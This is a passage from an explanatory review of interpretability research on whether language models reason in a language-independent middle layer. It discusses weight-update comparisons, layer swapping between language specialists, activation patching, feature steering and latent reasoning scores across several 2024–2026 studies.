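Some of the differences in how the weights change may have nothing to do with language, because two training runs in French could also end with somewhat different weights if they saw the examples in a different order. A mean over 15 language pairs can also hide a pattern, such as closer agreement between French and Spanish than between French and Chinese. Still, these numbers show that the middle of the model changes more similarly across languages than the ends do, though not identically. Lasbordes and colleagues call the middle a "largely language-agnostic reasoning core", which assumes that the changes that differ between languages do little for the reasoning.

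### Where is the change largest?

The disagreement about size may come partly from how the studies measured it. Gurgurov and colleagues divided each update by the size of the original weights, and Lasbordes and colleagues did not. If the updates to two layers both have a norm of 1, but the original weights have a norm of 50 in the lower layer and 25 in the upper one, the absolute changes are equal while the relative change is 0.02 in the lower layer and 0.04 in the upper one. Both studies could be right about the same model if its original weights were smaller in the later layers. Each group reported only its own measure, so the published results can't show whether this explains the disagreement.

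The choice of measure is unlikely to be the only explanation, because absolute changes can also grow with depth. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary SFT, with no switch of reasoning language, and added up the absolute changes in each layer's attention matrices. In OLMo2-13B, the total was about 0.05 in the early layers, rose steadily after the midpoint and passed 0.10 in the last layer. They suggest that the training signal weakens as it travels back from the output through the layers.

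This finding is a bigger problem for Gurgurov and colleagues' interpretation than the difference in measures. If SFT changes later layers more even when the language stays the same, then large changes in the later layers of a French model are poor evidence that those layers handle French. A better test would compare the French model with a copy of SmolLM3-3B that went through the same training in English. Gurgurov and colleagues trained an English copy with SFT but did not compare its weight update with the others. Lasbordes and colleagues similarly object that the study compared the trained models' accuracy with that of the original model, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the reasoning language from the effect of further training.

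The starting models also differed. SmolLM3-3B could already write long reasoning traces in English, and much of what it had to learn was how to write them in another language. Qwen3-8B-Base was a pre-trained model without this training, so its specialists had to learn the whole format along with the language. Their updates therefore include many changes unrelated to French or Swahili, which could even out the differences between layers. Lasbordes and colleagues repeated their French experiment on the base version of SmolLM3-3B, which would have made the two studies easier to compare, but they reported only benchmark scores for it.

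The training data might matter too. About 73% of the examples used to train the Qwen specialists were mathematics or code, and the French examples averaged 13,700 tokens. Gurgurov and colleagues used a broader mix of subjects, with non-technical material the largest category, and their examples averaged about 4,500 tokens. The SFT learning rate is a less likely cause, since both teams used 5 × 10⁻⁵ and went through their data twice.

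Both teams also used the optimiser AdamW, which adjusts each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradient. A layer with a weak training signal can therefore change almost as much as one with a strong signal. This may be why the Qwen updates were so similar in size at all depths. It also means that equal updates don't show that every layer needed to change equally.

### Does a larger update mean a larger change in function?

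The results of Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the size of a weight change doesn't show how much it affects the model's output. RL moved the weights about a tenth as far as SFT did, yet they report that it changed the model's predictions more. When they patched hidden states from the French model into the original one, the layers that controlled the output language were well below those whose weights had changed most.

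A weight matrix acts on hidden states, so the effect of changing it depends on which directions those states occupy. A large update along directions the states rarely use will change very little, while a small update along a direction that determines which language or solution method the model uses could change the whole trace. The Frobenius norm adds up both kinds of change without distinguishing them.

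The most direct test of whether weight change tracks internal change is by Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*. They studied six sets of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each set contained a base model, a version trained to follow instructions and a version trained to reason. For every model, they recorded activations at 11 points in each layer and measured how similar the activations at each point were to those at every other point. They then reduced this table of similarities to a coordinate for each layer, g, which describes where the layer sits in relation to the rest of the model. For a layer ℓ, the displacement caused by reasoning training is

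|g_ℓ(reasoning) − g_ℓ(base)|.

Displacement was concentrated in short runs of neighbouring layers. Weight change, measured relative to the original weights as in the study of SmolLM3-3B, was spread across the model and had no matching peaks. Lee and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to compare how the two measures ranked the layers. The correlation is 1 when the rankings match and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Across twelve comparisons, two for each set of models, the median was −0.014.

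They then tested which measure was better at finding useful layers. They copied a block of layers from the reasoning model into the instruction-following model, without further training, and tested the result on mathematics problems. They chose the block either by its displacement or by centring a block of the same width on the peak in weight change. The displacement-based blocks gave higher average accuracy in all 18 comparisons, which covered six models and three benchmarks. These are not 18 independent results, since each model used the same displacement-based block on all three benchmarks. But they do show that picking the layers that changed most is a poor way to find the layers that matter for reasoning.

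The models in this study learned to reason, but none switched reasoning language. Weight change may be a better guide to changes in language than to changes in reasoning, though the patching result from SmolLM3-3B casts doubt on this.

Zhao and colleagues found conflicting evidence in OLMo2-13B, where the layers whose weights changed more also had hidden states that differed more from those of the base model. The correlation between weight change and the cosine similarity of the states was −0.79. The results probably conflict partly because the two teams measured different things. The hidden state at layer 30 carries the effects of changes in all the layers before it, so differences tend to build up with depth even if every layer changes by the same amount. Weight change also grew with depth in that model, so the two would be correlated even if neither caused the other. Lee and colleagues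 measured each layer's relation to the other layers, which is less prone to this build-up but could miss changes that leave those relations intact.

Training changes the last layers most, but Zhao and colleagues don't treat those layers as the most useful ones. They also trained models with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. When they spread these matrices over all the layers of OLMo2-7B, the model solved 28% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. It solved 37.5% when they put about the same number of trainable weights into one fifth of the layers, away from both ends of the model. In the 1-billion-parameter model, training only the last fifth of the layers gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers.

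In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different method. They fine-tuned four models of up to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. To find which components a model relied on, they estimated how much corrupting the information carried by each connection between components would worsen its answer. The important components were concentrated in a few layers, which were often not the layers where attention patterns had changed most. None of the tasks involved long reasoning, and the study tracked changes in activity rather than in weights. Still, it suggests that even an accurate account of what changed inside a model may not show which components the model uses.

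The length of training may matter as well. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning at first changes mostly a model's behaviour, and only later its representations. It describes models that learned English and French in pre-training and were then trained further on English alone. Early in the further training, a little French text restored their French almost immediately. Later, relearning French took them nearly as long as learning it took a model that had never seen any. This experiment is about losing a language, so it doesn't show how deeply a model changes when it learns to reason in a new one. But specialists that train on around 10 billion tokens have had a long time to change, and evidence from brief fine-tuning may not apply to them.

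### Why might the six updates agree?

These objections apply less to agreement in direction than to size, because agreement compares the specialists with one another. If French and German training push 200 million weights in similar directions, the two specialists have probably learned some of the same things, though it is harder to establish what those things are.

The updates may be alike because the specialists learned a method of reasoning that doesn't depend on language, as the surface view holds, or because they were trained on the same material. The French and Swahili traces came from the same English originals, so both specialists learned to take the same steps in the same order, including the same checks and dead ends. Training on traces originally written in each language might have made the updates less alike.

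Numbers and formulas are largely the same in all six languages, and the translator was prompted to leave the names of variables and functions in code unchanged. Mathematics and code made up nearly three-quarters of the examples, so the specialists spent much of their training predicting the same tokens as one another. They also all had to learn the general format of a long trace, including when to stop reasoning and give an answer. Both factors would make their weight updates more alike, whether or not the reasoning itself was independent of language.

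The agreement was limited to the middle layers, though, whereas shared problems alone might be expected to produce similar updates throughout the model. The low agreement at both ends fits the idea that the outer layers convert between a particular language and a more general form, which the evidence on single words also supports. The pattern across layers therefore supports the surface view more strongly than the figure of 0.6 does. Neither study gives much support to the English-centred view, which predicts the largest changes at both ends of the model, in the layers that convert to and from English-like states. The changes in SmolLM3-3B were smallest near the input, and those in Qwen3-8B were about the same size everywhere.

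Further training runs could separate the effect of language from that of the material. Researchers could train a second French specialist on the same examples in a different order. If the cosine similarity between its middle layers and those of the first were only 0.6, then switching from French to German would have added no measurable difference. If it were 0.9, much of the gap between French and German would be due to the language or its translation. Training one specialist in French and another in German on separate sets of problems would show how much of the similarity remains without shared material.

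An even closer comparison is possible without new training. For each language other than English, Lasbordes and colleagues also trained an English-pivoted specialist. The native French specialist and the English-pivoted French specialist started from the same weights and trained on nearly the same problems, so they differ mainly in the language of the trace. The published weight analysis covers only the six native specialists, but the team has released all the models, and anyone with enough memory to load two of them could compute the cosine for each layer. If the reasoning language is a surface feature, the middle layers of this pair should agree about as well as those of two French specialists that saw their training data in different orders.

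Even a large gap between them would not show whether the differing weights affect the reasoning. There is already a hint that they do, because giving the French specialist the English specialist's middle layers improved its accuracy, while giving it the German or Chinese specialist's did not.

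## Can the reasoning language be switched while the rest of the model stays the same?

Comparing weights shows where training changed a model, but not what the changes do. To learn that, researchers have to alter one part of the model and see how its output changes. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) similarly argues that prompting and fine-tuning can change a model's language without revealing how the model represents the choice of language. If the surface view is right, researchers should be able to switch the language of a trace without disturbing the reasoning. They should also be able to replace the layers that do the reasoning and still get a trace in the same language.

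Researchers have had some success both in switching a model's reasoning language and in improving its reasoning without switching the language. Gurgurov and colleagues got a model that reasoned only in English to write mostly French by replacing a single hidden state, although they didn't report whether it still solved the problems. Lasbordes and colleagues copied ten middle layers from their model specialized in English into the one specialized in French. The French model kept reasoning in French and became more accurate. This result is probably the best evidence so far that reasoning language is a surface feature, although only layers from the English model helped.

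### Setting the language with one hidden state

In the first version of their paper, Gurgurov and colleagues ran the original SmolLM3-3B and its French-trained copy on questions from MGSM, a set of grade-school mathematics problems in several languages. They compared the two models' hidden states layer by layer. The cosine similarity dipped in layers 6–8, within the first quarter of the model's 36 layers.

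They then used activation patching to test whether these layers affect the language. They took the French model's hidden state at the marker that opens the reasoning trace, averaged it over many prompts, and replaced the original model's state with the average, one layer at a time. About 80% of the original model's output was in French when they patched layers 6–8, compared with about 1% when they patched other layers.

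In the sum h = c + u, each French-model state has its own content c but roughly the same language part u_fr, so the average is about c̄ + u_fr, where c̄ is whatever the problems have in common. Because of this averaging, the patch carried the language and very little about any one problem. French training would have changed the upper layers a lot, but the original model's upper layers produced French without it, so they evidently could already do so.

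However, the patch acts only at the first step of generation. After that, the original model continues from its own French text, and a French opening may be enough to keep it writing in French. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, a prefix added to an instruction reliably kept the trace in the prompt's language until the trace closed. So the patch may do little more than typing "D'accord" at the start of the trace would.

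One difficulty with this explanation is that patches in late layers almost never produced French, even though a patch just below the output should control the first word most directly. Perhaps the first token is usually a line break, which is the same in every language. A late patch would then change little beyond that token, whereas a patch at layer 7 also changes the marker's states in all the layers above, which can affect later tokens through attention. An easy test of the original explanation would be to give the unpatched model the same first French word and measure how much of the trace stays in French.

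The missing accuracy figures are a bigger problem. The patch overwrote whatever the model had stored at that marker about the problem, replacing c with c̄. The model could look back at the question and recover, but it could also have written fluent French that went nowhere. A gentler intervention would add the difference between the two models' average states:

h + (c̄ + u_fr) − (c̄ + u_en) = c + u_fr.

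If a model's internal states are roughly the sum of a language part and a content part, adding the difference between two languages' average states changes the language and leaves the content alone. *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (2026) compares this kind of steering with a method that calculates the smallest change needed for the current state. The second method did better overall in five of eight models, and the paper concludes that steering alone can control the language while keeping the text coherent. But coherent text can still contain bad mathematics, so this doesn't show whether the reasoning survives.

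### Where layer swapping comes from

A layer swap replaces a block of layers in one fine-tuned model with the same block from another model fine-tuned from the same base. Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues introduced the method in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) to improve mathematical performance in languages with no mathematical training data. They fine-tuned two kinds of "expert" from Llama 3.1 8B, each on 30,000 to 40,000 examples. One kind was trained on mathematical word problems in English, and the other on general, non-mathematical instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese.

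In the mathematics experts, the first 16 of 32 layers hardly changed. In the language experts, the largest changes were in the attention weights of the first and last few layers. Bandarkar and colleagues restored the first five and last two layers of the mathematics experts to their original values, and the experts kept their improvement. Since those layers weren't needed for the new skill, the language expert's layers could replace them.

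The combined models did better than the mathematics experts in Swahili and Telugu but worse in Bengali and Japanese. On the Swahili version of MGSM, the original model solved 24.8% of problems, the mathematics experts averaged 29.5%, and the combined models averaged 32.4% with the default settings. In Telugu the combined models were 2.6 points ahead of the mathematics experts, and in Bengali they were about a point behind. In Japanese they were about four points behind, which Bandarkar and colleagues attribute partly to weak Japanese experts. They suggest that the outer layers act as language "interfaces" to a model that reasons mostly in English.

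They also expected longer training to make the two experts diverge until a swap needed a buffer of averaged layers or stopped working. So far, the experts had changed so little that one's layers could still use the other's hidden states.

### English layers in a French model

Lasbordes and colleagues put this to a much harder test, since each of their specialists had trained on about 10 billion tokens. Their two models also had the same skills and differed only in language. Write F₀ to F₃₅ for the layers of the French specialist and E₀ to E₃₅ for those of the English one. The combined model runs

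F₀ … F₁₂ → E₁₃ … E₂₂ → F₂₃ … F₃₅,

with no buffer and no further training. Layer E₁₃ had learned to work on states from E₁₂, and now received states from F₁₂. If the two specialists had come to represent problems in incompatible ways, the model should have produced nonsense.

They chose these layers, where the six specialists' weight updates agreed most, after trying seven ten-layer windows in the French model. Windows near the input left the traces in French but improved accuracy little. It rose noticeably only when the window included the middle of the model.

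The table gives average accuracy on five tests: grade-school mathematics, general knowledge, graduate-level science, the AIME mathematics competition and coding. The last column covers only AIME.

| Language | Native specialist | After the swap | English-pivoted specialist | Share of gap closed | Share closed on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.36 | 74.74 | 75.04 | 89% | 48% |
| German | 72.59 | 75.15 | 75.67 | 83% | 50% |
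| Spanish | 72.41 | 74.80 | 74.32 | all of it | 46% |
| Swahili | 66.98 | 69.09 | 70.52 | 60% | 22% |
| Chinese | 70.80 | 71.62 | 73.89 | 27% | 25% |

The share closed is the gain from the swap divided by the original gap between native and English-pivoted reasoning. For French it is

(74.74 − 72.36) / (75.04 − 72.36) = 2.38 / 2.68 = 0.89.

Nearly all the swapped models' traces stayed in the target language. Based on the published spread between runs, the random error on a difference between two of these averages is about 0.4 points. The gains in the first four languages are well above that, while the Chinese gain of 0.82 is borderline. The French figure may be slightly too high because Lasbordes and colleagues picked the window using the French tests. But they reused the same window for German, Spanish and Swahili, and the gains were almost as large.

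The 89% is an average, and the results differ between easy and hard problems. On French grade-school mathematics, the swapped model scored 97.4%, ahead of the English-pivoted specialist's 94.5%. On AIME, where long reasoning matters most, it recovered only about half of the gap. Scores above the specialist's on easier tests offset this shortfall in the average. The English middle layers therefore transfer much of the English advantage, but not all of it. The rest could come from the outer layers, or from the effect of writing and rereading French.

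The complete English specialist averaged only 38% on the Swahili tests, yet putting ten of its layers into the Swahili specialist raised the latter's average from 67% to 69%. Those layers had not been fine-tuned on any Swahili. The English specialist's trouble with Swahili must therefore lie mostly in its outer layers, as one would expect if the outer layers handle the language and the middle ones handle the problem.

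On the base version of SmolLM3-3B, the same swap raised the French average from 53.6 to 55.0, closing about three-quarters of the gap with English-pivoted reasoning, which scored 55.5. Most of the improvement came from grade-school mathematics and general knowledge. The AIME score rose by less than a point, and the science score fell.

Lasbordes and colleagues also checked whether English layers bring in English assumptions, using Global-PIQA, a test of everyday and often culture-specific knowledge written by native speakers. The swapped models did about as well as the native specialists or slightly better. However, the English-pivoted specialists, which reason entirely in English, also did about as well. If reasoning in English doesn't noticeably lower scores, the test probably can't detect any bias that ten English layers might add.

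### Is the language set early or late?

In the French specialist, traces stayed in French for every window within layers 0–22, but not when the window extended above layer 22. The limit was lower for Chinese. With layers 13–22 from the English specialist, roughly 60% of the Chinese traces switched to English partway through, so Lasbordes and colleagues used layers 13–20 instead, and the traces stayed in Chinese.

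The French specialist continued to reason in French even when the windows nearest the input replaced its layers 6–8 with layers that had learned only from English traces. This looks hard to reconcile with a language switch at layers 6–8 in SmolLM3-3B. The layer numbers are comparable because Qwen3-8B also has 36 layers.

The two experiments may be measuring different things. Patching tests what a particular hidden state causes. The original SmolLM3-3B supports both French and English, so its upper layers presumably need some signal about which to write, and the state at layers 6–8 could supply it. A layer swap tests which layers' weights produce the tendency to write French. The French specialist's upper layers were trained on billions of tokens of French traces, and may produce French whatever signal they receive from the lower layers. The English specialist's upper layers may produce English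 in the same way.

On this account, the early layers encode which language to use, the late layers produce text in that language, and long training makes the late layers less responsive to the early ones. The earlier layer-swapping work offers some support, since after much shorter training some effective combinations took no top layers from the language expert. The order also resembles what Dumas and colleagues found in word translation, where the model determined the output language before the concept. But nobody has located both the early and the late layers in the same model.

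The Chinese traces are also relevant to the patching result. They began in Chinese but drifted into English, so a few words in a language at the start don't always keep a model in that language. Whether the model stays in it probably depends on the upper layers.

### Why did only English layers help?

To see whether any other specialist's layers would do, Lasbordes and colleagues put layers 13–22 from the German and Chinese specialists into the French one:

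| Source of layers 13–22 | Average accuracy in French |
|---|---|
| French (no swap) | 72.36 |
| English | 74.74 |
| Chinese | 72.34 |
| German | 72.12 |

They think this confirms that the improvement comes specifically from the English layers. It also rules out the idea that mixing any two models would help.

The absence of a loss is at least as relevant as the absence of a gain to whether languages share their reasoning layers. Replacing layers trained on French traces with layers trained on Chinese ones, in a model that read and wrote French, made a difference of 0.02 points. Because of random error, the true difference could be up to about a point in either direction. The dependence view predicts that exchanging the middle layers will disturb the reasoning, but the exchange did not do so on these tests.

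This result could be less impressive than it looks because the specialists share a base model. If fine-tuning changed little of importance in layers 13–22, any specialist's version of them would work. The gain from English layers suggests that fine-tuning these layers does matter. Putting the base model's own layers back and measuring how much accuracy falls would test this directly. Despite the equal accuracy, the model with Chinese layers could also have used different methods or made different mistakes.

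The English advantage has at least three possible explanations. Lasbordes and colleagues favour the one closest to the English-centred view, which is that pre-training left the middle layers aligned with English. On this account, the English specialist's reasoning could build directly on those layers, while the other specialists' reasoning fit them less well.

Another possibility is that the English specialist had better training data. It learned from the original traces, whereas the other five learned from machine translations done piece by piece, which made them less coherent. The French, German and Chinese layers would then be about equally good and the English ones better, which matches the table. Lasbordes and colleagues acknowledge that translation errors mostly affect the native specialists, and expect better translations to narrow the gap.

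The third explanation is that English takes fewer tokens, so the English specialist saw more examples for the same budget, about 481,000 compared with 448,000 in French. This explanation seems unlikely, because the Chinese specialist saw about 479,000 and its layers brought no gain.

Training an English specialist on traces translated into English from another language would help separate the first two explanations. If its middle layers still improved the French model, English itself would be the likely cause. If they didn't, the advantage would come from the quality of the text, and the surface view could account for the whole experiment. I would not put much weight on the English-centred reading until someone has done this.

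### Borrowing features from a stronger language

In *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tried a finer intervention than moving whole layers. They suspected that models have the features they need to reason in languages such as Korean, Thai or Swahili, but that these features are less active in those languages than in English.

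They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into features, on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. To choose features for Korean, they collected problems that the model solved in English and failed in Korean. At every token they noted the most active feature, then kept the features that came top somewhere in the English traces and nowhere in the Korean ones. They dropped the most common half of these as too generic, along with the rarest tenth. While the model wrote in Korean, they added the vector

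Δh = α Σ_f w_f d_f

to its hidden state at each new token. Here d_f is the direction of feature f, w_f is its average activation in correct English traces minus that in correct Korean ones, and α sets the strength.

On a set of 311 harder mathematics problems, steering raised Gemma's accuracy in Korean from 49.2% to 52.4%. Its accuracy in English was 56.9%, so steering closed 42% of the gap between the two languages. It closed 41% of the gap for Vietnamese but only 11% for Thai. Accuracy rose in all 40 combinations of model, test and languages, though sometimes by very little. On grade-school problems in Swahili, Qwen's accuracy rose from 15% to 20%, compared with 95% in English.

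The models mostly kept writing in the target language. In 37 of the 40 combinations, the share of sentences in that language changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. The largest change was in Vietnamese with Spanish features, where the share fell from 99% to 90%.

Spanish features also worked. They usually brought smaller gains than English features on the harder problems, but on grade-school problems they improved Qwen's performance in Korean more than English features did. This fits better with the idea that any language in which the model reasons well can supply useful features than with an advantage unique to English. Of the 28 features chosen for English and Korean, 25 were active in both languages, though typically more weakly in Korean. Song and colleagues associate some of them with concepts such as quantity and rate.

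The control results are less clear. When Song and colleagues added random features instead, accuracy fell slightly in Thai and Korean, as they had expected. In Vietnamese it rose to 52.3%, more than with the chosen features (51.8%). The Korean gain from the chosen features amounts to ten extra problems, so the Vietnamese difference could easily be chance, but so could some of the successes. Song and colleagues also appear to have picked the features using the same problems they used to measure the gains.

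The reverse test is more convincing. Suppressing the chosen features while the model reasoned in English lowered its accuracy by 3 to 7 points, depending on the feature set, compared with less than 2 points for random features. The chosen features therefore do seem to contribute to mathematical reasoning. If they are also less active in Korean, the reasoning language changes how strongly the model uses a mechanism that the languages share, which is a mild version of the dependence view. But the questions were also in Korean, so some of the weaker activity may come from reading the problem rather than reasoning about it.

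### Removing the language part

Instead of adding something from English, one can take the language out. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, did this with ten open models and eleven languages. (They are a different team from the one that measured fine-tuning in OLMo2-13B.) They averaged the hidden states at the last token of the prompt for each language, and used the averages to find the directions in which languages differ. If P is the projection onto those directions, the intervention is

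ĥ = h − λPh,

where λ sets how much to remove. In terms of h = c + u, it subtracts some or all of u. In their main experiment, they removed this part in the middle layers and restored it higher up, so that the model could still write in the right language.

Average accuracy on MGSM rose in all ten models, by between 0.5 and 3.5 points. The Qwen3 models' gains are weak evidence about reasoning in other languages, because those models matched the language of the question only about 27% of the time before the intervention. But two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 matched it more than 90% of the time, before and after the intervention, and they gained 2.0 and 2.4 points.

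When Zhao and colleagues removed more of the language part without protecting the output, accuracy kept rising, but the models increasingly wrote in English. This makes the link between removal and accuracy hard to interpret, since a model may do better simply because it has switched to its best language. Removing the language part in the upper layers made the models write in the right language far less often, much as swapping layers above 22 did in the French specialist. After the removal, hidden states from other languages also moved towards the English ones. This happened even with Chinese in a model trained heavily on Chinese, which gives the English-centred view some support.

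One of the largest gains was in English, where a distilled Llama model went from 79% to 85%. If the method worked only by making other languages less distinct, English should have gained little. Each score is based on 250 problems, and random features raised Vietnamese accuracy by four points in the steering experiment, so some of the gains may be unrelated to language. Removing an equal number of random directions would be a useful comparison.

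Zhao and colleagues conclude that language and reasoning are separable. The protected version of their experiment supports this, because the models reasoned at least as well without the language part in their middle layers. But on the strict surface view, the language part has no influence on how those layers solve a problem, so removing it and restoring it later should not have changed accuracy. Insofar as the gains are real, the language part was unnecessary in the middle layers and slightly reduced accuracy.

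## Does a model reach its answer by the same internal steps in every language?

Layer swaps show that some parts of a model can be exchanged between languages, but they don't show how an answer forms while a model works on a problem. To study that, researchers have stopped models partway through a reasoning trace to see whether they can already answer, and have looked for the answer in the models' layers.

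On grade-school problems, answers seem to form in similar ways in every language, though less often in Swahili and Telugu. A shared mechanism would explain this, but different mechanisms could produce the same measurements. There is much less evidence for competition problems, where models seldom have the answer before they write it down.

### How early does the model have the answer?

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied three models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The test questions were MGSM and 60 problems from AIME, each in 11 languages. Each model first wrote a full reasoning trace in the language of the question. The researchers then cut the trace at different points, every 10% of its sentences for MGSM and every 5% for AIME, and made the model give a numerical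 answer immediately.

A correct answer after half the trace doesn't show that the model worked it out silently, because that half may already contain the answer. Liu and colleagues therefore defined a latent reasoning score. Let a(r) be the share of problems that the model gets right after seeing a fraction r of its trace. Among those problems, let g(r) be the share for which the visible text already contains the answer. The score is

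LRS = ∫₀¹ a(r) (1 − g(r)) dr.

The product a(r)(1 − g(r)) is the share of all problems that the model gets right before the answer appears in the text. The integral averages this share over all possible cut points in the trace.

Suppose that a model solves 20% of problems with no trace, 60% with half of it and 90% with all of it. Suppose also that the answer is already visible in none of the first group, a fifth of the second and all of the third. The products are then 0.20, 0.48 and 0, and joining these points with straight lines gives

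LRS = 0.5 × (0.20 + 0.48)/2 + 0.5 × (0.48 + 0)/2 = 0.29.

These are some of the results for the 32-billion-parameter model:

| Language | Average accuracy over all cuts, MGSM | Latent reasoning score, MGSM | Latent reasoning score, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| French | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Chinese | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Japanese | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
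| Swahili | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Telugu | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that in languages with little training data, latent reasoning is much weaker and models rely more on fully written reasoning. The first conclusion follows from the scores, but the second doesn't. Dividing the score by the average accuracy gives the share of correct answers that came before the answer was visible. The share is 71% in English and 79% in Swahili. Swahili scores lower because the model gets fewer problems right wherever the trace is cut, not because it needs to write the answer out first. A model that misread about half the Swahili questions and solved the rest as it does in English would produce roughly these numbers.

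The score also depends on how a model writes. Nemotron-32B, a stronger reasoning model built on the same base, scored 0.11 in English on MGSM. It often states the answer in the first fifth of the trace and then keeps checking it, so few of its correct answers count as latent. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had no special training on long reasoning traces, still scored higher in English (0.57) than in Swahili (0.33), so the difference between languages doesn't come from imitating DeepSeek-R1.

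Some of the early answers may be memorised, since MGSM problems have been public for years. To test this, Liu and colleagues took questions that the models could answer without a trace and changed one number in each. With ten attempts per question, the 32-billion-parameter model still produced the old answer for 32% of the English questions and 37% of the Swahili ones. These figures are slightly too high, because about a tenth of the edits left the correct answer unchanged. When the researchers reworded the questions without changing the numbers, the model solved 81% in English and 83% in Swahili. So memorisation explains some of the early answers, but probably not most of them.

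### Do similar curves mean the same mechanism?

Liu and colleagues applied the logit lens to each layer to see where in the model the answer emerges, recording the correct answer's rank among all possible next tokens. Within each model, the rank changed from layer to layer in much the same way in all 11 languages, even though accuracy differed widely. This pattern varied more between model sizes than between languages. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the mechanism is largely the same in every language.

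This inference is weaker than the curves suggest. The answer is a number written with the same digits in every language, and the model has to produce it next, so the last layers must rank the same token first regardless of what happens in earlier layers. The researchers also tracked only the first token of the answer. In a model that splits numbers into digits, that would be the "6" of "60", and the curve would be the same if the answer were 61 or 600.

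The curves for two languages can rise similarly in the middle layers even if the model uses a different method in each. A model could find 15 × 4 by doubling 30, or by adding 15 four times. If both methods finished at the same layer, the curves for "60" could be identical. They could also be identical if the model calculated the answer in English but recalled it from memory in Swahili. When the visible trace already contains the answer, the curve may only show the model copying it. A useful control would be to plot the curve for a task that needs no reasoning, such as repeating a number from the prompt. If that curve had the same shape, the arithmetic curves would mostly reflect how the model prepares to write a number.

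Still, the curves should have shown a difference if a model solved problems in its early layers in French but only near the output in Swahili, so they rule out that possibility.

Liu and colleagues also compared hidden states. At each cut, they measured the cosine similarity between the state at the last visible token and the state at the same point in the English trace. The similarity was high for well-resourced languages, including German, Russian and Chinese, and lower for Japanese, Swahili and Telugu. They conclude that reasoning in other languages converges on an English-centred pathway.

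Liu and colleagues' comparison of correct and incorrect answers makes this less certain. German states were almost as similar to English ones when the model got the German problem wrong as when it got it right. They interpret this as a stable pathway that doesn't depend on success. But if similarity measured a shared route to the solution, it should drop when the German reasoning goes wrong. It may instead reflect content the two texts share, such as the same story about apples. In Thai, correct answers did come with greater similarity to English, which better fits their view that similarity reflects a shared pathway.

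Another problem with the test for an English centre is that it compared each language's similarity to English with its average similarity to the remaining languages. For German, that average includes Swahili and Telugu, which would lower it even if German were as close to French as to English. The low similarity for Swahili could also be partly an artefact of trace length. In the 14-billion-parameter model, MGSM traces averaged 11 sentences in English and 33 in Swahili, so the halfway points of two traces may not fall at the same step of the solution.

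### Looking for the shared circuit directly

A more direct approach is to find the parts of a model that do the calculation in each language and count how many are the same. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) did this with 13 models of up to 32 billion parameters. They wrote the same sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words, as in "44 + 22" and "forty-four plus twenty-two". The problem therefore no longer looks the same in every language, which was one weakness of the rank curves. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning first.

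To find the relevant units, they paired each sum with a version in which plus and minus were exchanged. They then estimated how much each unit's activation contributed to preferring the answer to the original. The top 1% of units formed the circuit for that way of writing sums. They measured overlap as the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either:

| How the sum is written | Median accuracy | Overlap with the circuit for digits |
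|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 means that two circuits of 100 units share about 25, and 0.069 means they share about 13. Two random sets of this size would share about one. The circuits therefore overlap far more than they would by chance, but most of their units differ.

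The models got most of the Italian sums wrong, so the low overlap doesn't necessarily mean that they have a separate method for Italian. Within each language, they tended to solve the sums that activated the digit circuit more strongly, and almost always failed when it was barely active. Replacing the circuit's activations confirmed that it affected the answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit found with any one of the four formats predicted success in the other three once de Varda and colleagues balanced the share of correct answers. The models seem to have one arithmetic mechanism that some languages activate less reliably, much like the features Song and colleagues found to be less active in Korean. De Varda and colleagues caution that using the same units doesn't establish that the model follows the same procedure.

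Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, looked at weights instead of activations. They searched three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters for weights that matter for grade-school mathematics but not for general language tests, running the search separately in English, German, French and Hindi. The sets of weights found for each language partly overlapped, with the most overlap in the middle layers. Setting these weights to zero generally reduced mathematical ability much more than other abilities.

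Hindi's set overlapped more with the German and French sets than with the English one in many layers, which is surprising if English is the hub. But English had the largest set, which limits how much Hindi's could overlap with it. If English has 200 such weights and Hindi has 100, the overlap cannot exceed 100/200, or 0.5, even if every Hindi weight is also an English one. Shomali and colleagues mention this explanation and also the possibility that languages other than English share a mechanism of their own.

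Both studies are mainly about arithmetic. When Shomali and colleagues slightly strengthened the mathematical weights, the improvements came mostly from corrected calculations, while the logic of the solutions stayed largely the same. A model could add numbers by the same internal steps in every language and still plan its solutions differently in each.

### On hard problems, the writing matters more

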